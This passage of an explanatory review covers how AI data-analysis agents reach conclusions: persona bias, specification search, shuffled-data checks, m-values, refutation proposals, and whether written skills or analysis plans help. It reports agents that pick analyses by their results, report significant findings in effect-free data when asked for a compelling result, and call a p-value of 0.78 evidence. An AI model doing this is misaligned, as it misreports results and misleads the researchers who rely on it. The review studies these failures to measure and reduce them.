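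These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who used the same survey and found that an assigned anti-immigration view left the overall estimates unchanged. In the persona study, the two camps had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents read them and planned further models, and diverged more when each agent picked one estimate to report. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't require ten rounds, and they compared all the estimates from each run instead of a single chosen one. They also compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one. If beliefs shift estimates about equally in both directions, that difference would be only half as large as the one between two opposing camps, and harder to detect in 20 runs.

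Differences between the models may also matter, but the persona study found similar gaps with Codex on GPT-5.4. It also found them when the quantity to be estimated was held fixed, so freedom to redefine the effect can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that agents revise their analysis repeatedly and then choose one version, since revision after seeing results raised false positives even for agents with no assigned belief.

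Comparing verdicts rather than estimates can also make the same behaviour look very different. In the forecasting experiment, a sentence about earlier research changed yes-or-no answers considerably, but a small influence is enough to change a borderline answer. Measures of significance can also exaggerate a disagreement. The gap between the two camps' z-statistics was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams, although the agents' gap in estimates was smaller.

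Newer models may respond differently, and Gunsilius and colleagues caution that specific findings about agents' behaviour soon go out of date. But their tests from November 2026, which didn't involve personas, show that some newer agents still choose analyses by their results. When asked to produce a compelling finding from simulated data with no effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time. On real data about fast-food restaurants, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. GPT-6 Luna, the agent whose immigration result Gunsilius and colleagues corrected, had also favoured its analysis when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search.

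### Trying to refute a claim first

Reviewers found few problems in the final reports of the persona study. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. In a sample of 40, 31 were sound according to at least two of three human experts. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, about as much as a journal reader would see, but nothing about the other 99 models.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes that an agent's main job should be to look for ways a claim can fail, and that each claim should come with evidence of such an attempt. Part of its argument is that serious attempts at refutation take time, which used to be a reasonable excuse for omitting them, but agents make them much quicker and cheaper. An analysis in the persona study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher could commission 20 hostile re-analyses for less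 than $35.

Two AI agents with opposite beliefs about immigration ran a simple regression and found essentially the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Each had a defensible reason, but neither applied the other's objection to its own result. An agent assigned to refute the anti-immigration agent's report would probably have tried the country adjustment, and the reader would have learned whether the finding held after it.

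But an agent told to find fault may do so even when there is none. In Balani and Panda's experiment, a model told to look only for weaknesses cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. It cited the sample size or called the results suspiciously uniform, although the effect was large and highly significant. Under the proposal, agents that judged their own refutations could end up dismissing real effects instead of reporting false ones.

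Under the proposal, an agent would have to look for an effect in order to refute a null result. In the immigration data, about 23% of Claude Code's models were significant in one direction or the other, so an agent determined to refute Brady and Finnigan would nearly always find a significant result to report. This is still specification search, despite the better motive, and it needs the same corrections.

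Both problems call for a rule that the agent doesn't control. The proposal cites POPPER, in which an agent designs the tests but a fixed formula combines their results, as evidence that refutation with a controlled error rate is feasible. The formula also doesn't require a claim to pass every test, which matters because a real effect with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Tests on the same table share its chance patterns, so a finding that arose by chance may pass many of them. This is one reason the proposal also has agents design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations. Nobody can randomly assign immigration to countries, but a later survey could at least test the claim on new data.

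It is also unclear who should do the refuting. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether quantitative social science is reproducible. People working with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

The persona study suggests measuring how unusual a result is instead of trying to overturn it. Its m-value is the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. Agents estimate it by running many plausible analyses and logging them all. If three of 100 gave an estimate at least as extreme as the reported one, m would be about 0.03. Of the human teams' immigration analyses, 13.5% had an m below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool.

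That excess could mean that people selected striking results, or that they used sound methods the agents rarely tried. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat a study by 164 human teams, and the two distributions of results differed. An unremarkable m-value doesn't prove that a result is sound either. If most agents would fit a regression to the tumour data with the outliers left in, the spurious association would look typical.

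## Codex: testing whether a conclusion survives changes to the data

The m-value compares an analysis with other analyses of the same table, so it can't show what the agent would have concluded if the table had contained no relationships to find. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on real tables and on copies with every relationship removed, and compared the answers. On the real tables, the agent's average answer was yes for six of the 11 questions. Five of those answers passed both of the researchers' checks, and one failed.

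The experiments date from April 2026, and the agent ran on GPT-5.2-Codex at its high reasoning setting.

### Predictability, computability and stability

The checks come from a framework that Bin Yu, a Berkeley statistician and one of the researchers, has developed with colleagues since 2020. Predictability means that a conclusion must agree with reality, for example by predicting data the analyst hasn't used. Computability largely means that other people can rerun the code. Stability means that a conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and the analysis. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, argue that traditional statistics often fails to account for the uncertainty from an analyst's many choices. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (2026) applies the stability test to language models, where it also covers changes to the prompt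 and the model.

### Two hundred runs per question

The agent receives a table, a description of its columns and a yes-or-no question. It returns an explanation and a score from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). Its prompt includes instructions to consider statistical significance and to answer no if there is no evidence of a relationship.

The researchers first change the input in five ways that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

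- add irrelevant columns
- replace the column names with "feature1", "feature2" and so on
- shuffle the column names but keep the descriptions
- add a sentence expressing a strong belief that the answer is yes
- add a sentence expressing a strong belief that the answer is no

The agent analyses each version 20 times, which gives 100 scores. The researchers then repeat this with the values in each column shuffled independently. Shuffling keeps each column's values but removes its relationships with the other columns, so the right answer is no.

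The "Yes check" tests whether the average of the first 100 scores is above 50. A program draws 100 of those scores at random, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at or below 50, and it must be below 0.05.

The "Overlap check" compares the scores from the original table with those from the shuffled one. The program fits a smooth curve to each set and measures the area that lies under both:

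overlap = ∫ min(f_original(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Suppose 90% of the original scores are above 40, but only 5% of the shuffled ones are. If the scores are divided into just these two ranges, the overlap is 0.10 below 40 plus 0.05 above it, or 0.15, which is below the researchers' limit of 0.2.

| | Overlap below 0.2 | Overlap of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average clearly above 50 | Stable signal | The yes may not come from the data |
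| Average not clearly above 50 | Some signal, but too little for a yes | No support for a yes |

The 100 runs on the original table mix five versions that differ in incidental features such as column names. Scores could vary because the agent is sensitive to those differences or because it makes different choices each time it runs. Comparing the average scores of the five versions separates these causes. The version explained less than 6% of the variation in scores in every dataset, and chance alone would produce about 4% with five groups of 20 runs. Nearly all the variation therefore came from rerunning the agent. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, for most of the models it tested, differences between runs under the same conditions were a bigger problem than changes in the conditions.

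The leading sentences therefore had little effect on Codex, although a sentence about earlier research strongly affected the forecasting agents in Liu's experiment. Models seem to differ in how much stated beliefs affect them. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona study on immigration, agents with opposing beliefs again reached opposing results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

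### Adding a known amount of signal

To validate the checks, the researchers needed data with a known answer. For each dataset, they fitted a regression, took its predictions as the signal, and added random noise to create a new outcome. The amount of noise determined the share of the variation that the signal explained:

noise SD = signal SD × √((1 − share)/share)

The noise has to be about ten times as large as the signal for a share of 1%, and three times as large for 10%. A third version contained only noise. The agent analysed each version 25 times.

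When the data contained only noise, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the signal grew, the scores generally rose and the overlap with the shuffled data fell. Two datasets showed the opposite trend because their questions concern an effect in a specific direction, and the signal ran in the opposite direction. For example, one question is whether having children reduces extramarital affairs.

So the checks respond to signal, but 11 noise datasets are too few to measure a false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 11 would come back without a false positive 9% of the time.

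### The eleven real datasets

The datasets come from BLADE, a benchmark of tables and questions from published research.

| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, original | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
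| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between capuchin monkeys? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
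| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's use of social information vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues write that a yes answer is not well supported in six of the datasets. In five of those, the agent's average answer was already no. The checks still matter for these five because at least one run on every dataset ended in yes, and a user who ran the agent only once could have received that answer.

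The schools question is the only one that had an average score on the yes side but failed a check. The researchers compare it with the mortgage question, which has a similar average but passes both checks, and conclude that the schools answer may not be grounded in the data. That seems too harsh, because shuffling the schools data lowered the average score by 39 points, compared with 24 for mortgages, so the agent was clearly responding to something in the table. It rarely scored the shuffled data highly, with an average of 17 and a standard deviation of 11. On the original data the standard deviation was 20, so the overlap between the two sets of scores probably comes mostly from runs that found little evidence in the real table. Those runs may have differed from the rest because the question doesn't specify whether to adjust for differences between districts, such as family income. A user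 should probably treat the answer as unsettled and specify the adjustment before asking again.

A failed check doesn't establish there is no effect either. The title of the 2008 paper behind the capuchin question states that location outweighs the advantage of numbers, yet the agent's average score was 30. The agent may have missed a real effect or answered no because only one of the two factors mattered.

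Shuffling removes all signal, but some users care only about effects above a certain size. So the researchers also compared the original data with synthetic versions in which the signal explained 1% of the variation. The red-card and mortgage answers no longer passed, because the agent answered yes on average even when the signal was this weak.

### How the agent found effects in shuffled data

On shuffled data, the average score corresponded to "no" for all 11 questions, but some individual runs still ended in "yes". In one run on the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair. The p-value was 0.78, and a regression gave a p-value of 0.87. But the agent wrote that the data provided evidence of an effect and gave a score of 80, as if a high p-value meant strong evidence.

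In other runs, the agent picked the most favourable of several tests. On shuffled chimpanzee data, one model gave p = 0.012 for sex but no significant effect for age or help, and a second model showed no significant effects. The agent called this a weak yes and gave a score of 60. A Bonferroni correction for the six tests in those two models would raise the p-value to 0.07.

A different prompt can produce far more false findings. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna data from three real studies, with fake treatments that had no effect, and asked for a compelling finding. The model reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets. Codex was prompted to answer "no" unless it had evidence, so its low scores on shuffled data may not hold when a user asks for something interesting.

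Shuffling every column may also make the test too easy. It breaks the relationships among the other columns, such as the one between age and years of marriage, so an agent might notice that the table looks artificial. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with negative controls, since it is often hard to remove only the signal. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled only the treatment in two of their studies, which preserved more of these relationships.

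### Stated confidence and measured stability

The researchers tested whether an agent could judge the stability of its own conclusions, which would make 200 runs unnecessary. They had a second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex review the code and conclusion of each run without doing any new analysis. The copy estimated how many of 100 repetitions, with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a higher score. The researchers then compared this estimate with the share of other runs that actually scored higher.

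The rank correlation between the two was 0.34 on the original data and only 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the reviewer's estimates were least useful where a user would most need a warning. Most of the estimates fell between 30 and 70.

The task was unusually hard, though. Scores on the question about instructors' looks had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so a few points could move a run from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A reviewer could correctly judge that the answer was a stable yes without knowing where that run ranked. The low correlations are better evidence against using this particular estimate than against asking an agent how sure it is.

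Calibration, the usual standard for stated confidence, also differs from rank correlation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

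Newer models have also been poorly calibrated, at least when answering questions from documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated, with mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence was too high but still useful for ranking answers.

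### Compared with a significance test

The two checks evaluate the whole agent, including how it chooses a test, interprets the p-value and words its conclusion, whereas a significance test evaluates one chosen statistic. The checks don't require anyone to choose a statistic, and they can expose an agent that correctly calculates p = 0.78 but still reports an effect.

However, the p-value in the Yes check differs from the one in a significance test. It reflects uncertainty about the agent's average score, and more runs reduce that uncertainty. It doesn't reflect the chance that another sample of mortgage applicants would give a different result, because every run on the original data analyses the same applicants. A chance pattern in that sample can therefore pass both checks. If Kucharski's random data did contain the gap between women and men that Claude Code reported, the agent would probably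 find it again in most runs, and shuffling would remove it.

The shuffled runs could provide an ordinary p-value if the researchers used them differently. Suppose an agent analyses the original table once and 100 copies in which only the outcome column has been freshly shuffled. If two copies score at least as high as the original, then

p = (2 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.03

This is a permutation test with the agent's score as the statistic. If the outcome is unrelated to the other columns, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, however many analyses the agent tries in each run.

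Either approach costs far more than a t-test. At the price and speed reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 200 runs would cost $336 and take 50 hours of agent time, although they can run in parallel. Clear cases need fewer runs, and for eight of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs on the original data usually gave the same classification as all 100. The mortgage question needed nearly all 100, and even that may not be enough. If its true average is the observed 53.5, another 100 runs would fail the Yes check about a third of the time. Very small samples can pass the check too easily, because if three runs all score above 50, every resampled average will too, and p will be about 0.0001.

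*TruthInsightBench* (2026) found that coding agents rarely checked whether their analysis would still report a phenomenon in data without a signal. Other researchers don't seem to have adopted the two checks yet, or published results for newer models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) mentions tests of this kind only in its review of earlier work.

### Errors that the agent repeats

Agents often make the same mistake in every run. In Miao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 reached the wrong decision in all three runs on 32% of the hard P-Bench tasks. If errors were independent across runs, this would have happened on about 7% of the tasks.

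The checks catch a repeated error only if it also occurs on shuffled data. An agent that always misreads high p-values as strong evidence will also answer yes on shuffled data, so the Overlap check will expose the error. It will also expose AgentAda's test of whether airline passenger numbers predict a shifted copy of themselves, because that test would succeed with any series.

The spurious tumour regression would probably pass this test, because it depends on one tumour being extreme in both mutation burden and purity, and shuffling usually separates those values. An agent that kept the outlier every time would answer yes on the original data and mostly no on the shuffled data, which is the pattern for a stable signal. An agent that overlooked a common cause every time would pass for the same reason. In the example from AgentAda's prompt, the common cause is a loss of interest that leads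 people both to ignore emails and to cancel. Catching these errors requires a different analysis, such as a rank test for the tumours or an experiment that sends the emails at random.

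## Written skills and analysis plans: when guidance helps

An agent that keeps the same outlier in every run needs instructions to analyse the data differently, and a written skill is an obvious way to give them. Advocates of skills assume that agents go wrong because they lack a field's procedures. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write that agents usually return working code, but that a defensible analysis depends on choices such as which test the field accepts.

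The evidence that written skills help agents is mixed. Curated skills raised agents' pass rate from 34% to 51% in the benchmark most favourable to skills. In an experiment on data-science tasks, agents given skills written by a language model did no better than agents given a guide to arranging office supplies. Neither study measured how often agents report findings in data that contain none.

### An office-supply guide as a control

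The easiest way to get skills is to have a language model write one for each type of work and use it unedited. Huang tested this in July 2026 in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, one each for data cleaning, database queries, statistical analysis and structured reporting. Each skill contained a procedure, worked examples and reference notes.

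Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 14 tasks of each type. They did each task three times, and Huang counted the majority result.

| Text added to the task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Procedure | 67.5% |
| Procedure and examples | 68.5% |
| Procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Office-supply guide of the same length | 66.9% |

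No version of the skill produced significantly different results from the task alone. The full skill turned 19 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures. The 95% interval for its effect runs from −3.8 to +2.0 points, so a large average benefit on these tasks is unlikely.

The office-supply guide, an irrelevant text as long as the skill, tests whether the skill's advice was useful but the longer prompt cancelled out the benefit. If that had happened, the skill should have clearly beaten the guide. It was ahead by only 0.6 points (interval −2.2 to 3.4).

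### Advice that repeats, conflicts or misses the problem

Huang gives a different explanation for each level of difficulty. On easy tasks, the advice was redundant. The models passed 97.6% of the reporting tasks and 88.9% of the database tasks without a skill, so instructions for steps such as joining two tables mostly covered what they could already do.

In data cleaning, general rules sometimes conflicted with the task. The pass rate fell from 57.1% to 50.8% with the full skill. One task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the reference notes recommended forward-filling, which copies the value from the row above. If the ages are 22, blank, 38 and 60, the median is 38, but forward-filling gives 22. The model followed the notes and failed the task. If the rows are in no particular order, the copied age is also arbitrary.

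Huang then added a sentence that gave the task priority over the skill. This fixed 12 of the 23 results that the skill had spoiled but caused failures elsewhere, and the pass rate for data cleaning rose only to 51.6%.

The models passed 29.4% of the statistics tasks without a skill and 28.6% with one, which Huang attributes to weak computation or statistical reasoning. Computation was probably much of the problem, because the models couldn't run code. One of the datasets, PlantGrowth, contains the dried weights of ten plants in each of three groups. To compare the control group with the first treatment, a model would have to calculate two averages and two variances, combine them into a t of 1.19, and convert that into a p-value of 0.25. The automatic check allows an error of about 0.01. A skill that recommends Welch's t-test doesn't help with this arithmetic, which a data-analysis agent would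 do in Python or R.

### SkillsBench and the hundred-year flood

Skills helped much more in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where the agents could run code. The benchmark has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, and each task has its own curated skills. The task doesn't mention the skills, so the agent has to find and open them itself. Each skill has to apply to a whole class of problems, and the researchers checked that it didn't give away the answer.

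Curated skills raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In finance and economics, the pass rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%.

One of the largest gains was on a statistical task, using flow records to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the functions to call and the distribution to fit, Log-Pearson Type III, which is the US Geological Survey's standard choice. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

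The method takes the logarithm of each year's peak flow and calculates the flood expected once in T years as

log₁₀(flood) = average of the logs + K × standard deviation of the logs

K depends on T and on how skewed the logs are. Suppose the logs average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a hundred-year flood, K is 2.33 if the logs are symmetric, which gives an estimate of about 2,900 cubic feet per second. If their skewness is 1, K is 3.02 and the estimate is about 4,000. An agent that assumes symmetry when the logs are this skewed will underestimate the flood by more than a quarter. The claim that agents lack procedure fits this case well, because a short record may fit several distributions about equally well, so the agent can't discover the agency's convention from the data.

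However, the average gain of 16.6 points overstates how much skills would help on an arbitrary task. It is better read as the benefit of a good skill on a task where an agent needs one. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between runs with and without skills, and their checklist requires a task to be significantly easier with skills. They also took skills from the top quarter by quality.

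Evidence that curated skills do harm is weaker. The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, including one on correlating economic series after removing their trends. Li and colleagues suggest that a generic recipe replaced a better approach on that task. But its pass rate fell by only 5.6 points, or three of 54 runs, and the largest drop on any task was 7.4 points, or four runs. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

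### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent used that skill to attempt the task.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
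| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some self-written skills led the second agent into errors. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the curated skill included several checks on the result. The self-written skill instead had a single script, with limits so loose that it accepted an implausible answer. In another task, the first agent wrote that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the second agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. But the scan's units were ambiguous enough that the researchers later changed the test to accept millimetres.

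In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never opened the self-written skill. That makes the drop of about 11 points hard to explain, since an unread skill shouldn't lower the score. Missing runs seem to count as failures, but they account for at most three points of the drop.

*SoK*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The benefit of curated skills has therefore been stable across versions, but the harm from self-written ones was much smaller in the earlier version.

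### AFTER: a narrow recipe and a broad reference

Skills written by a model did better in AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills, including one for statistics. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each skill, one adapted by hand from public sources and one generated by a model. In the basic test, a model answers in a single call, without tools.

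Averaged over 13 models, the generated skills added 2.7 percentage points to the share of attempts that passed every check, and the handcrafted ones added about 0.1. The generated skills did better than the handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models.

One possible reason is that the two versions of the database skill differ in scope. The handcrafted one covers only how to turn an unfamiliar SQLite database into structured text, while the generated one is a broad reference to joins, rankings, running totals and slow queries. A task that involves a database is more likely to need something from the generated one, so the comparison doesn't separate how well each skill is written from how well it matches the tasks.

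Breadth seems to have had the opposite effect in the other two studies. Huang's broad skills contained rules that conflicted with particular tasks. In SkillsBench, the longest documentation added only 0.7 points, though just five tasks had documentation that long. A broad reference can probably help if it lists options for the model to choose from, but do harm if it prescribes one method for every case.

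The generated skills raised the pass rate on data scientists' tasks by about five points, but judging by the percentages, this result probably comes from only about 20 tasks. In a separate set of 185 tasks from all roles, the generated skills slightly lowered the pass rate on data-science tasks for all six models with a usable result.

Belikova and colleagues report that weaker models benefited more consistently. The small Gemma 4 E4B gained 4.6 points from its better skill version, compared with 2.5 for GPT 5.4. However, GPT-oss-20B gained only 0.4 points, while the larger GPT-oss-120B gained 2.4.

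Feedback from failed tasks made the handcrafted skills more useful. After Codex revised them once, the pass rates of three models rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points. But revising a skill after seeing results can fit it too closely to the examples. In a test on document skills, a system called EvoSkill, which learned from one task at a time, raised scores on the tasks it learned from by 14.9 points but lowered scores on new ones by 2.7.

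### Different tests of different things

| | Huang's experiment | SkillsBench | AFTER, basic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the skill | Written by a model, unedited | Curated by contributors | Handcrafted or written by a model |
| How the model gets it | Always in the prompt | Agent opens it when needed | Always in the prompt |
| Can the model run code? | No | Yes | No |
| Requirement for a pass | Output matches the reference | All automatic tests pass | All automatic tests pass |
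| Change in pass rate | −0.8 points | +16.6 points | +2.7 (generated), +0.1 (handcrafted) |

These tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. The ability to run code isn't enough by itself, because the agents with self-written skills in SkillsBench had it too. The authorship labels are also imprecise, since Kassis and colleagues say that their own skills usually begin as a language model's draft, which people then review and revise.

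Another difference is whether someone has already matched the skill to the task. In all three tests, this had been done to some extent, whereas AgentAda had to search its library for each question. Kassis and colleagues report that *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit can shrink toward zero when agents search a large, uncurated collection. Adapting reasonably relevant skills to the request recovered much of the loss. With retrieval and adaptation, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 57.7% to 65.5%.

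*SkillBuffBench* (2026), released in November, is designed to compare picking a skill by hand with selecting one automatically from an installed library. So far it describes only the design.

None of these three benchmarks measures a false-positive rate. In Huang's statistics tasks, a model passes if its numbers are right, whatever conclusion it draws from them. A skill that stopped agents from reporting differences due to chance could leave all these scores unchanged. Experiments on null data, such as the one that added a 5% rule to forecasting agents' prompts, give more direct evidence that written guidance reduces false findings.

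### A correct plan and the wrong formula

An analysis plan is more specific than a skill because it sets out the method for one study. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and follows such plans. The data came from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a disease that damages central vision. That study's original analysis code served as the reference.

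The researchers ran three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork) three times at each of three levels of guidance, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote a plan from a description of the outcomes and then carried it out. In the last nine, it received a plan based on the published methods.

All nine of Claude's own plans chose the right general methods, but the two best plans led to the worst analyses. One plan treated starting vision as a continuous number, but the code divided it into categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the main model, but the code included it. The least specific plan led to an analysis with the correct number of eyes and nearly the correct main result. These cases show that code doesn't always follow a good plan, but nine plans are too few to establish that planning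 and coding skill are unrelated.

The injection error also occurred when the researchers supplied the plan. The main analysis used a Cox model to estimate how quickly eyes reached 70 letters on an eye chart. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434, meaning that an eye that could read five more letters at the start reached 70 at a 43% higher rate. The plan included an instruction to leave out the injection count, with an explanation. A likely reason is that injections accumulate during treatment and partly reflect how the eye is doing, so adjusting for them can remove some of the association being studied.

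Every run that adopted the plan's data structure included the injection count anyway. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, roughly halving the apparent advantage of better starting vision. In the other four, it stayed close to the reference. The study isn't entirely consistent about the correct model. A note to its results describes the injection count as a required variable that Claude failed to treat as changing over time.

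The supplied plan did fix another error. When Claude wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because the code used a strict inequality that excluded eyes exactly at the limit. When the supplied plan included eligibility rules, all but one of the completed runs analysed the right number. The researchers suggest that models follow instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out.

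One run also concluded that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach 70 letters, whereas the published analysis found no drug effect on that outcome. But the published analysis is itself flawed, because it violates the Cox model's assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time and treats two eyes of the same patient as independent. None of the original runs tested whether the hazard ratios were constant. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, Claude carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it evidently could do them and had only lacked the instruction.

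### Three mice and three hundred cells

Scientific Agent Skills, the library that Kassis and colleagues describe, contains 163 skills, including several for statistics and study design. The skills.sh page *Statistical Analysis* gives an overview of one of them. The agent must define the quantity it is estimating and the units sampled, check the test's assumptions, and report effect sizes with their uncertainty. It must also name the correction it used for multiple comparisons. The skill contains a warning that numerical checks "cannot certify assumptions or scientific validity".

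A rule in the library's study-design skill addresses a common source of false findings. If a researcher measures 100 cells from each of three mice, the sample size is three, because cells from the same mouse resemble one another. The information in such a sample is equivalent to

number of cells / (1 + (cells per mouse − 1) × r)

independent cells, where r is the share of the variation that lies between mice. If r is 0.1, the 300 cells are worth 300/10.9, or about 28. Suppose an agent compares three treated mice with three untreated ones and the treatment does nothing. If it counts every cell as independent, its standard error will be too small by a factor of √10.9, or 3.3. It will then report a significant effect in about 55% of such experiments instead of 5%.

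An agent that hasn't learned this rule could therefore benefit greatly from one line of text. But Kassis and colleagues do not report testing whether the library improves agents' work, and all of them are current or former employees of K-Dense, the company that maintains the library. Current models may already apply the rule, or they may have learned it and still fail to use it, as Claude did with the diagnostic checks.

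The agent also has to open the skill. At first it sees only a name and a short description, typically 67 tokens long. If these seem relevant, it reads the instructions, typically about 2,900 tokens, and then any reference files it needs. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent may not open the skill when a user asks "which customers are happiest?", because the question may not seem to need a statistical procedure. The description reproduced in Moltchat Agent Commons' *statistical-analysis skill* covers such requests by including users who want to compare groups but never name a test.

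### Sales before Christmas

A statistical skill can't supply facts about a particular business. Suppose a shop starts an advertising campaign in mid-December. Sales average €14,000 a day over the next 14 days, compared with €10,000 over the previous 14, with a standard deviation of €2,000 in both periods. The standard error is €756 and t is 5.3, so an agent could correctly report a highly significant increase and still be wrong to credit the campaign. The agent needs to know that sales rise before Christmas every year, which it can't learn from a table that covers only four weeks.

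Now suppose the agent knows about Christmas and compares the same 14 days with those of the previous year, when sales averaged €13,600. The difference is €400, with t = 0.53 and p about 0.6. If the agent reports that the campaign raised holiday sales by 3%, it has accounted for Christmas but skipped the significance test.

The two gaps call for different guidance. A general skill can include the test, because the procedure is similar for many tables, but the facts have to come from the user, a description of the dataset or a search. The card explaining codes and units in Necula's Eurostat experiment supplied such facts, and it improved accuracy without any statistical advice.

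Facts can also make a chance result more convincing, as Claude Code's explanations did for the patterns in Kucharski's random data. If sales happen to be high in one week of March, an agent may well find a school holiday to explain them, so it needs to test whether the difference could be due to chance before it looks for a cause.
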